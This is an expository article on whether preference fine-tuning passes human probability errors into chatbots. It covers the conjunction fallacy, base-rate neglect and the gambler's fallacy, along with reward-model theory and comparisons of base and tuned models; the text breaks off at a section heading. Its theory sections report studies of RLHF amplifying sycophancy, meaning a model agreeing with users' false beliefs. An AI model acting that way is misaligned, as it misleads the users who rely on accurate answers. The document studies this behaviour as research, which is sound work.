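# Preference fine-tuning and human probabilistic fallacies in language models

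## Three errors of probability and how language models are trained

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training AI chatbots. People called raters compare answers written by a language model and mark the one they think is better, and the developer then adjusts the model to write more answers of the kind they favour. Raters are as prone as anyone else to three well-documented errors about chance, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than one part of it (the conjunction fallacy), give too little weight to how common something is (base-rate neglect), and expect luck to even out after a streak (the gambler's fallacy).

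A language model could acquire these errors at two stages of training. It first learns from a large amount of human writing, which contains the errors along with many textbook explanations of them. It later learns from human judgments of its own answers. Either stage could introduce a fallacy or remove one, and we can't tell which stage did so by examining only the finished chatbot.

### The conjunction fallacy

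Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so the probability of both cannot exceed the probability of A (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). This conjunction rule holds for any two events, whether or not one affects the other. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A.

The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That option cannot be more probable. If 5 in every 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers,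 even if every teller is a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this by representativeness: people judge probability by how closely a case resembles a type. Linda seems like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" alone. When other students ranked a list of statements by how well Linda resembled the typical member of each class, their average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the average ranking by probability. When Linda was described only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule. Practising physicians, despite their medical knowledge, broke it in 91% of direct comparisons when they ranked the symptoms a patient might have.

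Besides the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Small changes in the wording of the question greatly changed the error rate.

| Question | People asked | Share committing the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: which statement is more probable? | 142 | 85% |
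| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Linda: which statement would you bet on to win $10? | 60 | 56% |
| Linda: ratings by graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
| Health survey: percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Health survey: percentages, with the share over 55 estimated first | 159 | 31% |
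| Health survey: "how many of the 100 participants" | 117 | 25% |
| Health survey: counts, with the number over 55 estimated first | 360 | 11% |

The 36% error rate for trained students comes from a version that set the two statements directly against each other. When the same pair appeared among eight statements to rank, doctoral students in decision science made the error about as often as novices (85% against 89%). Training seems to help people notice that the rule applies, but not to make the description less persuasive.

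*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports a wider range of error rates from earlier studies, from 87% when people rank statements to 22% when they estimate counts out of 100. It also describes a task that uses poker chips instead of personalities. A single player must draw a blue chip from a bag, while both members of a two-person team must draw blue. One team member has the same mix of chips as the single player, so the team can never be the better bet. Still, 29% of adults backed the team when the single player had 2 blue chips in 10, and 9% did when the single player had 8.

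Asking for counts does not always prevent the conjunction error. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people about "100 people like Linda". Separate groups estimated each category, and the average guess was about 10 bank tellers and 19 who were both bank tellers and feminists. The error did not appear with a second profile, James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, for whom people guessed 18 Republicans and 15 who were both Republicans and artists. Tversky and Kahneman had warned that they designed their problems to elicit the error, so their rates did not estimate how common it is. The 85% error rate applies only to the Linda question, and a test that asks a person or a model only that question measures very little.

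### Base-rate neglect

The base rate of something is how common it is before anyone looks at the particular case, and base-rate neglect is giving it too little weight. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) gives a clear example from medical testing, using round figures. In some region, 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram comes out positive for 90% of women who have it and 9% of women who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer?

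Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the true positives by all the positives:

P(cancer, given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of these test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive. That makes 98 positive tests, 9 of them from women with cancer. Most of the positives are false, even though the test is fairly good, because far more women are healthy than ill.

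Gigerenzer put this question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. 60% believed the answer was between 80% and 90%, and 19% said 1%, which is the prevalence and ignores the test result. By the end of the session, 87% could solve such problems by turning the percentages into counts. Counts help less without a lesson. Krauss, a researcher in mathematics education, cites a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 4% of people solved such problems when they saw probabilities and 24% when they saw counts.

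In the classic experiment, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. However strong a description is as evidence, moving from 30 engineers to 70 should multiply the odds by (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. A description rated 50% in the first group should therefore be rated about 84% in the second. The actual averages were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

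People used the base rate correctly when they had no other information. Asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups answered 30% and 70%. But one of the five sketches was deliberately uninformative: Dick was 30, married, able and well liked by colleagues. Both groups put him at 50%, so even worthless information was enough to make them ignore the base rate. Representativeness explains this too. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky give the example of Steve, who might be a librarian or a farmer. The number of farmers in the world has no bearing on how much Steve resembles one, so anyone who judges by resemblance will ignore it.

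### The gambler's fallacy

Two events are independent when the outcome of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Flips of a fair coin are the textbook case. After five heads in a row the chance of heads on the next flip is still 1/2, and the sequences HHHHHH and HHHHHT each have a probability of 1/64. Someone who thinks that tails is now due commits the gambler's fallacy. (The opposite belief, that a streak will continue, goes by the name of the hot-hand fallacy.)

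Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, describe a gambler who knows that red comes up on about 47% of spins at an American roulette table but, after five reds in a row, lowers the estimate for the next spin below 47%. They add that this pattern reliably appears in a subset of people, which is a weaker claim than the one about Linda. Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. Croson and Sundali (2005), in *The Gambler's Fallacy and the Hot Hand*, studied videotapes of casino patrons and found small but statistically significant effects of both biases. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to decide the opposite way from the previous case for reasons unrelated to the merits, as if a run of similar decisions had to be a mistake.

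The results here also depend on how researchers ask. People show more of this reasoning when they have to predict the next outcome than when they state a probability, and they switch between heads and tails too often when they try to write a random sequence. These are separate measurements, so a person or a model could pass one and fail another.

### Whether these answers are mistakes

Some psychologists and philosophers think most of these people are reasoning sensibly. The simplest defence is that a reader offered "bank teller" beside "bank teller and feminist" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer breaks no rule. When Tversky and Kahneman ruled this reading out with the "whether or not" wording in the table, the share choosing the popular answer fell from 85% to 57%. Misreading may therefore explain part of the effect,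 but a majority still erred.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, trace the ambiguity to the word "probability". In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or credible, and a listener who assumes that the experimenter described Linda for a reason will pick a meaning that makes the description relevant. They asked 18 students in Munich to explain the task to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases (18%) were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. The idea is good, but the sample is tiny.

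Misreading the words "probability" or "and" does not explain every case of the conjunction fallacy. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the question contained neither word. Students bet on short sequences of rolls from a die with four green faces and two red ones. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with an extra green at the front and can only come up if RGRRR does too. The longer sequence has a share of greens closer to the die's, and 65% of the students playing for a real $25 prize chose it.

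Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, argue that people follow probability theory, but with random error. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling past episodes and counting those that fit, and misreads each episode with some small probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d) × P + d, where P is the true value. With d at 0.1, an event with a true probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and a conjunction with a true probability of 4% gets 13.2%. The averages stay in the right order, but they are so close that random variation will often reverse individual estimates. This fits the finding that conjunction error rates range from about 10% to 85%, depending on how probable the parts are. The original model could not produce rates above 50%, and the 2016 paper extends it to do so. Costello and Watts also cite experiments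 in which the fallacy was just as common for questions about the eyes and hair of imaginary aliens, which is hard to explain by representativeness alone because nobody has a stereotype of these aliens.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues offer a more radical defence in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018). They argue that outside games of chance, people expect to learn from what happens, so they rate an outcome as likely when it would not surprise them. For example, four heads followed by two tails is less surprising than four heads alone, although it is less probable. When they reworded the standard scenarios to remove this kind of uncertainty, the conjunction effect shrank.

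*Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (Dorst, 2024) defends the gambler's fallacy without appealing to misreading or noise. It considers an ideal reasoner who does not know whether a process is steady (each outcome is independent), switchy (streaks tend to end) or sticky (streaks tend to continue), and who forecasts by averaging over these possibilities, weighted by how credible each is. Suppose the process is in fact steady. Sticky processes produce long runs that steady ones rarely do, whereas the output of a switchy process looks much like that of a steady one. The reasoner therefore loses confidence in "sticky" faster than in "switchy", and leans towards expecting reversals while still learning the truth. If memory is limited, the lean is permanent. The argument works best for the roulette player or the umpire, who have to learn how a process behaves. It is weaker for someone who has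 just read that a coin is fair and its flips independent. Dorst replies that such a person has evidently not applied that knowledge, which may be true but seems to describe the error rather than defend it.

If a question plainly asks for a probability and gives the information needed to calculate it, the correct answer is still 9%, not 90%. The defences affect what we can infer from a wrong answer. A model that rates the feminist bank teller as more probable may have learned how people use the word "probable" without holding a false belief about chance.

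### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Given the Linda problem, it might pick an option, invent a third, or continue the text with more questions, as in a psychology exam.

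Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. Skilled people or other models write these answers. Around this point the model also learns the chat format, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. That markup is rare in a base model's training data, so it is hard to ask a model exactly the same question before and after tuning.

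The next stage is preference fine-tuning. A rater compares two candidate answers to a request, using the developer's guidelines, which describe a good answer as helpful, accurate and harmless. The rater picks the better answer and sometimes marks how much better it is. In many projects, another AI model does some of the comparing. Nobody asks the rater to estimate a probability, and most of the requests have nothing to do with chance.

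A rater's fallacies can enter only through those choices. Suppose a user asks about the positive mammogram, and one answer works through the calculation to reach 9% while the other confidently states 90%. A rater who shares the gynaecologists' intuition may choose 90%, which is wrong. A rater with no opinion may choose the answer that shows its working, which is correct here. Errors can also enter when the rater has no false beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman point out that "feminist bank teller" is arguably the better reply to the question "What do you think Linda is up to these days?", because it conveys more and is only slightly less likely to be true. Raters who reward the better reply can therefore favour a less probable one.

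Developers train language models on these choices in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the raters' choices to train a reward model that can score any answer. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods use only the rater's choice between answers, not the reasons for it.

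Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a rater, checks the model's answers. The tasks include mathematics problems with a known result and code that must pass tests. Problems like the mammogram one suit this method very well because they have a single correct number. Developers vary the order of the training stages and often mix or repeat them, so if a chatbot handles base rates better than its base model, the improvement may come entirely from RLVR or instruction tuning rather than preference fine-tuning. Isolating the effect of preference fine-tuning requires comparing the model just before and just after that stage.

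### What preference fine-tuning could do to a fallacy

Preference fine-tuning could add an error of probability to a model that previously favoured the right answer, if raters prefer answers that contain the error. It could also remove an error, if raters reward careful working and the model starts to check its answers against the rules of probability.

Preference fine-tuning could also reveal a fallacy the model already had. A base model that rambles instead of answering has no measurable error rate on the Linda problem, so the error shows up only once tuning has taught the model to answer. This looks the same as tuning adding the fallacy. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to get an answer from the earlier model another way, such as by showing it a few solved examples of the question format or reading the probabilities it assigns to the two options. If the earlier model already favoured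 the feminist bank teller, tuning did not create that tendency. The result could also differ between fallacies in the same model, since learning to use a base rate need not change how the model generates a random sequence of coin flips.

Many studies measure human-likeness, meaning how well a model predicts people's answers, right or wrong. A drop in human-likeness does not necessarily mean a gain in accuracy. On the Linda question, for example, 85% of people choose the conjunction, which is the wrong answer. A model that gives the conjunction a probability of 85% is perfectly human-like and usually wrong. It would become less human-like if it always chose "bank teller", which is right, but also if it always chose the conjunction, because it would then miss the 15% of people who answer correctly. On questions that most people answer correctly, a model that drifts away from human answers usually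 becomes less accurate.

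## When raters' errors should reach the model: the theory

RLHF turns raters' choices into scores, then uses the scores to tune the model. Both steps follow simple formulas. Together, the formulas predict how often the tuned model will commit a fallacy, given how often it did so before tuning and how often raters prefer the fallacious answer.

### From choices to scores

Most preference fine-tuning relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two options. It gives every answer a score, called its reward. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

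P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. When their rewards differ by 0.85, the higher-scoring answer wins 70% of comparisons, and when they differ by 2.2, it wins 90%. The reward gap can also be calculated from the win rate, as the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so a 70% win rate implies a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

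The developer adjusts the reward model until its predicted win rates match the real ones as closely as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the preferred answer is true. If raters choose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" in 70% of pairs, a reward model that fits that rate perfectly must score the feminist answer 0.85 higher.

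### From scores to a tuned model

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. Without the penalty, the ideal tuned model always gives the majority's answer.

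With the penalty, the ideal result has an exact form:

tuned probability = starting probability × e^(strength × reward) / Z

Strength here is the optimisation strength, which is how hard tuning pushes towards high-scoring answers, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting probability comes from the model just before preference fine-tuning, which has usually been through instruction tuning already. DPO aims at the same result. (The literature's notation is a trap. Some papers write β for the optimisation strength, others for the weight on the penalty, which is its inverse, and others for how consistent the raters are.)

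The formula reweights answers the model could already give. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

### The amplification theorems

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when tuning makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a user's false belief. Their Theorem 1 concerns any measurable behaviour g with a bounded range:

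average g after tuning − average g before = Cov(g, e^(strength × reward)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's own answers. If answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights, the covariance is positive and tuning increases the behaviour.

Their Corollary 2 covers behaviours that an answer either shows or does not. If the starting model shows the behaviour with probability p, then

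change in p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight e^(strength × reward) among answers that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. When tuning is weak, this is roughly the strength times p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward.

Shapira and colleagues apply their theorem to sycophancy only after proving it, by letting g stand for agreement with a false belief. The theorem also holds if g is 1 when an answer rates the feminist bank teller as more probable and 0 when it doesn't, or if g is the distance between a model's estimate and the correct 9% in the mammogram problem. However, the reasons for expecting raters to favour sycophancy don't apply to these errors, because liking agreement is different from misjudging a probability.

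### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the fallacious answer to some question 40% of the time, and raters prefer that answer in 70% of pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all fallacious answers have the same reward and all correct answers have the same reward. The formula then reduces to a rule about odds:

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^strength

The old odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the raters' odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. At strength 1 the new odds are 1.56, a probability of 61%. Corollary 2 gives the same answer, since 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.33 − 1) / 1.53 = 0.21, a rise of 21 percentage points. At strength 3 the rate reaches 89%. If raters prefer the fallacious answer in only 30% of pairs, the same procedure makes the fallacy less frequent.

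| Fallacy rate before tuning | Raters prefer the fallacious answer in | Rate at strength 1 | Rate at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% of pairs | 61% | 89% |
| 40% | 51% of pairs | 41% | 43% |
| 40% | 30% of pairs | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 70% of pairs | 11% | 40% |
| 1% | 70% of pairs | 2% | 11% |

These strengths are only illustrative, since a strength means nothing until we know the scale of the rewards.

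### Conditions for a fallacy to grow

An error reaches the model only if raters favour it on balance. This usually means that they choose the fallacious answer in most comparisons, but a biased minority of raters can be enough. If 10% of raters always choose the fallacious answer and the rest choose at random, it wins 55% of comparisons. At strength 3, that is enough to raise the model's rate of fallacious answers from 40% to 55%.

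Tuning may not make a fallacious answer more common even if raters choose it in most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak tuning the direction of change depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Under strong tuning, the highest-scoring answers dominate. Suppose 1 in 20 correct answers has an excellent explanation and beats the fallacious answer in 90% of pairs, while the other 19 lose to it in 70%. The fallacious answer still wins 67% of comparisons overall. Its rate rises from 40% to 44% at strength 1 but falls to 2% at strength 3, because the tuned model has learned to give the excellent explanation. This pattern seems quite plausible for the mammogram problem, where a clear count of true and false positives can persuade someone whose first guess was 90%.

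The effect of weak tuning also depends on how undecided the starting model is. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 when the model errs 40% of the time and 0.01 when it errs 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident starting model effectively eliminates the amplification, but this is true only of weak tuning. With stronger tuning, the fallacy still spreads. If raters prefer the fallacious answer 70% of the time, a fallacy rate of 1% rises to 11% at strength 3 and 98% at strength 10.

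The formulas also treat each question separately, as if raters had compared answers to that very question. In practice, few raters see a problem like Linda's. The reward model has to extrapolate from comparisons of emails, recipes and computer code, and it may have learned to reward detail or careful working. We can't tell which from the theorems, so we have to measure the reward gap on probability questions.

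### How often reward gaps occur

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap for sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?". For each question, they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to agree with the user in 64 and to correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

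They next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. A model tuned by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

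The instructions to agree or correct may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, so part of the measured gap could reflect a preference for encouraging language. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but none of its questions tested the three fallacies, and it doesn't estimate how often a fallacious answer receives the higher reward. Even in the test of sycophancy, the truthful answer received the higher reward on most questions.

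The theory also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that standard training can magnify subtle quirks in the preference data, so a reward model may favour an error more strongly than its raters did.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops a behaviour from becoming more common, a penalty subtracted from the reward of every answer that shows it. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.85 would hold the fallacy at 40%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of the behaviour. Such a detector is easy to build for a fallacy with a known correct answer, but a developer who has one might as well reward the correct answer directly.

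### Random noise and systematic error

Raters also make careless mistakes, which do much less harm. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models them as random flips, in which each recorded choice has the same probability of being reversed. If raters would prefer the correct answer in 70% of pairs and 20% of the labels flip, the correct answer still wins in 62% of pairs (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). The flips weaken the preference but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels flip. For the paper's corrected version of DPO, the bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2 × flip rate), which is 1.67 here, so getting back to the bound without flips takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

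Experiments with heavy label noise are consistent with this theory. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports one in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions. The improvement with scale still followed the predicted pattern, only slightly less closely.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for random error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who mislabel a pair more often when the two answers are close in value, with an adjustable consistency level that ranges from random guessing to no errors. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that standard training treats every rater error as this kind of noise, and they give the Linda problem as a counterexample. When most raters make the same mistake, more comparisons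 make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

Checking whether raters agree does not help either. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey, notes that annotators who all agree may all be mistaken. If raters answered the Linda problem as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, with 85% choosing the same option, a developer who looked only at agreement would consider the data unusually good.

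Older work on inferring people's goals from their behaviour suggests how much the distinction matters. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known goals and biases, and had a program infer the goals from the behaviour. Some people were short-sighted or averse to losses, and others misjudged probabilities through optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. When the program treated biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its guess before observing any behaviour. Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact size, was often enough to do much better.

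A bias can help a program infer someone's preferences if the program models the bias correctly. In a driving task, the simulated driver who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so the program learned almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned only a short way ahead and wanted to go fast swerved off the road to overtake, which revealed the preference.

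By the same logic, a developer who knew that raters neglect base rates could interpret a vote for "90%" in the mammogram problem as a wish for an accurate answer combined with a predictable mistake. Standard reward modelling cannot represent the mistake, so it treats the vote as a wish for "90%". Correcting for the mistake would depend on how accurately the developer modelled the raters. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small, specially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Both papers study people acting in simple tasks such as driving, so applying their results to raters who compare paragraphs is an extrapolation.

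### Does the pairwise loss itself cause base-rate neglect?

On the account so far, a fallacy needs raters who favour it. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, suggest that it might not. They found that finished models apply Bayes' rule when a problem supplies all the numbers but otherwise tend to judge by resemblance, and they conjecture that the habit of judging by resemblance comes from the formula used to train reward models. For each pair of answers, training minimises a quantity called the loss:

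loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Li and Rui observe that reward-model training always compares one preferred answer with one rejected answer, so it "disregards the base rate". They also note that it resembles contrastive learning, which trains a model to pick out whatever distinguishes a matching example from a non-matching one. They argue that this training makes the reward model too sensitive to distinctive features, and that reinforcement learning passes this oversensitivity on to the chatbot. They attribute the models' ability to use Bayes' rule to worked mathematics problems in the training data.

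The conjecture does not follow from the formula, because "base rate" means two different things in the argument. The loss does not depend on how common preferred answers are compared with rejected ones, since every pair contains one of each. The base rate in the mammogram problem is how common cancer is among women, and that number is in the question, which the reward model receives along with each answer.

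With accurate raters, minimizing the loss would train a reward model to use base rates. If 1% of women have cancer, the answer to the mammogram problem is 9%. If 10% have it, the answer is 53%. Raters who know this prefer "9%" to "53%" in the first case and the reverse in the second. A reward model that didn't use the prevalence would rank the two answers the same way both times, so it would get one comparison wrong, which would increase its loss.

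The formula discards information about how good the answers to a question are overall, which is harmless here. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to that question changes no prediction, so it doesn't change the loss.

The analogy with contrastive learning is weak for a similar reason. Some contrastive methods draw the non-matching example at random from the whole dataset, so the resulting score cancels out how common each item is. But in preference fine-tuning, both answers are typically replies to the same question from the same model.

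A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true. If the preference data rarely include the same description with different base rates, training does not push the reward model to use base rates, and it may instead score answers by how well they fit the description. A different loss would not fix this, because the problem would come from the choice of examples.

An experiment could settle this. Using one starting model and one set of questions and answers, a researcher would train two reward models, one on raters' pairwise choices and the other on scores that the same raters gave to each answer separately. The researcher would then use each reward model to tune a copy of the starting model, with the same optimisation strength, and repeat the procedure with labels that reflect correct use of base rates, labels that reflect base-rate neglect, and labels on unrelated topics.

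Li and Rui's test is a good measure. They asked models for the probability that a professor described in a short sketch is a computer scientist, when the sketch is drawn at random from a group with either 75 or 25 computer scientists in 100. Whatever the sketch contains, the odds in the first case should be 9 times the odds in the second, and a ratio of 1 means the model ignored the base rate. If the pairwise loss causes the error, the ratio should fall towards 1 in the models tuned on pairwise choices, even when the labels are accurate or unrelated to probability. If the raters cause it, the ratio should follow the labels under both kinds of training. Li and Rui tested only finished models, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

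### Four accounts and what they predict

The four main explanations of how preference fine-tuning relates to a chatbot's fallacies predict different results when researchers compare a model before and after that stage.

| Account | Effect of preference fine-tuning on the fallacy | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater bias | Rises on questions where raters favour the wrong answer | Reversing the labels reverses the change |
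| Inheritance from pretraining | Stays about the same | Models built on one base model share errors, whatever their tuning data |
| Side effect of assistant tuning | Rises or falls, regardless of raters' views on probability | Labels unrelated to probability produce the same change |
| Correction by tuning | Falls | The fall is largest where raters reward the right answer |

A tuned model can inherit a fallacy from the starting model even if raters make no mistakes, because tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by some factor. Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty carries over the starting model's biases even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the worked example, when raters choose the correct answer in 70% of pairs, the tuned model still commits the fallacy 22% of the time at strength 1. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement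 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also warns that biases learned from internet text can persist through RLHF.

The same paper lists two possible sources of side effects. Tuning makes a model's answers less varied, and it can also harm calibration, which is how well the probabilities a model gives to answers match how often they are right. OpenAI found that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration on question-answering. A third source could be raters' preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that raters favour text to which the base model assigns a high probability, even between equally correct answers. Rewarding familiar text makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whichever answer that is. If the effect is strong enough to cube the starting probabilities before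 they are rescaled to add up to 1, a fallacious answer with a 60% probability rises to 77%, while one with a 40% probability falls to 23%. The same tuning could therefore worsen the conjunction fallacy and reduce base-rate neglect in a single model, even if no rater has an opinion about either.

Correction is the rater-bias mechanism with the sign reversed, so both accounts could be right about different questions.

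## Base models and their tuned versions on the same questions

A base model and the chatbot built on it share an architecture, pretraining text and, when tuning begins, the same weights. If the two answer the same probability question differently, the cause is either post-training or how researchers asked the question. Several research groups have made this comparison, mostly on open models, whose developers release both versions. They usually compare a base model with a finished chatbot, so the measured change combines the effects of instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and, in recent models, RLVR. Only one group directly tested the use of base rates, while most tested other biases or general human-likeness.

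### More bias after tuning

The debate began with *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which found that tuned models showed human biases that their base models mostly lacked. It tested three biases. The decoy effect is a shift towards one product when a clearly worse version of it is added to the options. The certainty effect is an extra attraction to guaranteed outcomes. Belief bias is judging an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. The paper did not test the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect or the gambler's fallacy. The certainty effect comes closest to these, but it concerns how people act on probabilities they already know, not how they estimate them.

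For each bias, the researchers wrote one set of questions with the feature that sways people and a control set without it. In the control for the certainty effect, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The other version multiplies both chances by four, so the model chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000. Either choice can be sensible, but standard decision theory requires the same one in both versions. People tend to choose the chance of $4,000 in the control but the guaranteed $3,000 in the other version.

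The bias score is the share of questions on which the model picks the target option, here the $3,000, minus the same share in the control set. A model that picks it 90% of the time when it is guaranteed and 70% otherwise scores 0.20. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the score measures how much accuracy rises when believability favors that answer.

| Bias | GPT-3 base (DaVinci) | Instruction-tuned (DaVinci-002) | With RLHF as well (DaVinci-003) | T5 base → Flan-T5 | Mistral base → Instruct |
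|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, dearer target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

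Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on the certainty effect and belief bias, although the increase was not statistically significant for T5 on the certainty effect or for DaVinci-002 on valid arguments. The decoy results were less consistent.

Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had only instruction tuning, so a model can acquire these biases without preference fine-tuning. Only the step from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 adds RLHF. Between those two models, the certainty effect nearly tripled and belief bias rose slightly. OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained them, so even this comparison is weak evidence about preference fine-tuning.

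The base models' low bias scores are also hard to interpret. On the decoy questions, DaVinci picked the last option almost every time, regardless of its content. On the logic questions, a model that can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones will do equally badly with believable and invented material, so its bias score will be zero. In the GPT-3 family, bias scores rose together with accuracy on the logic task, so some of the apparent new bias may be a by-product of the model starting to understand the question.

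In one check, Itzhak and colleagues gave the Mistral base model a few examples of the question format, using harmless choices such as a white or a black shirt. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that the tuned model scored without examples. This suggests that tuning revealed a bias the base model already had. But the tuned model's score also rose with examples, and the other base models' scores stayed close to zero, so this explanation may hold only for Mistral.

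### Less bias in newer GPT models

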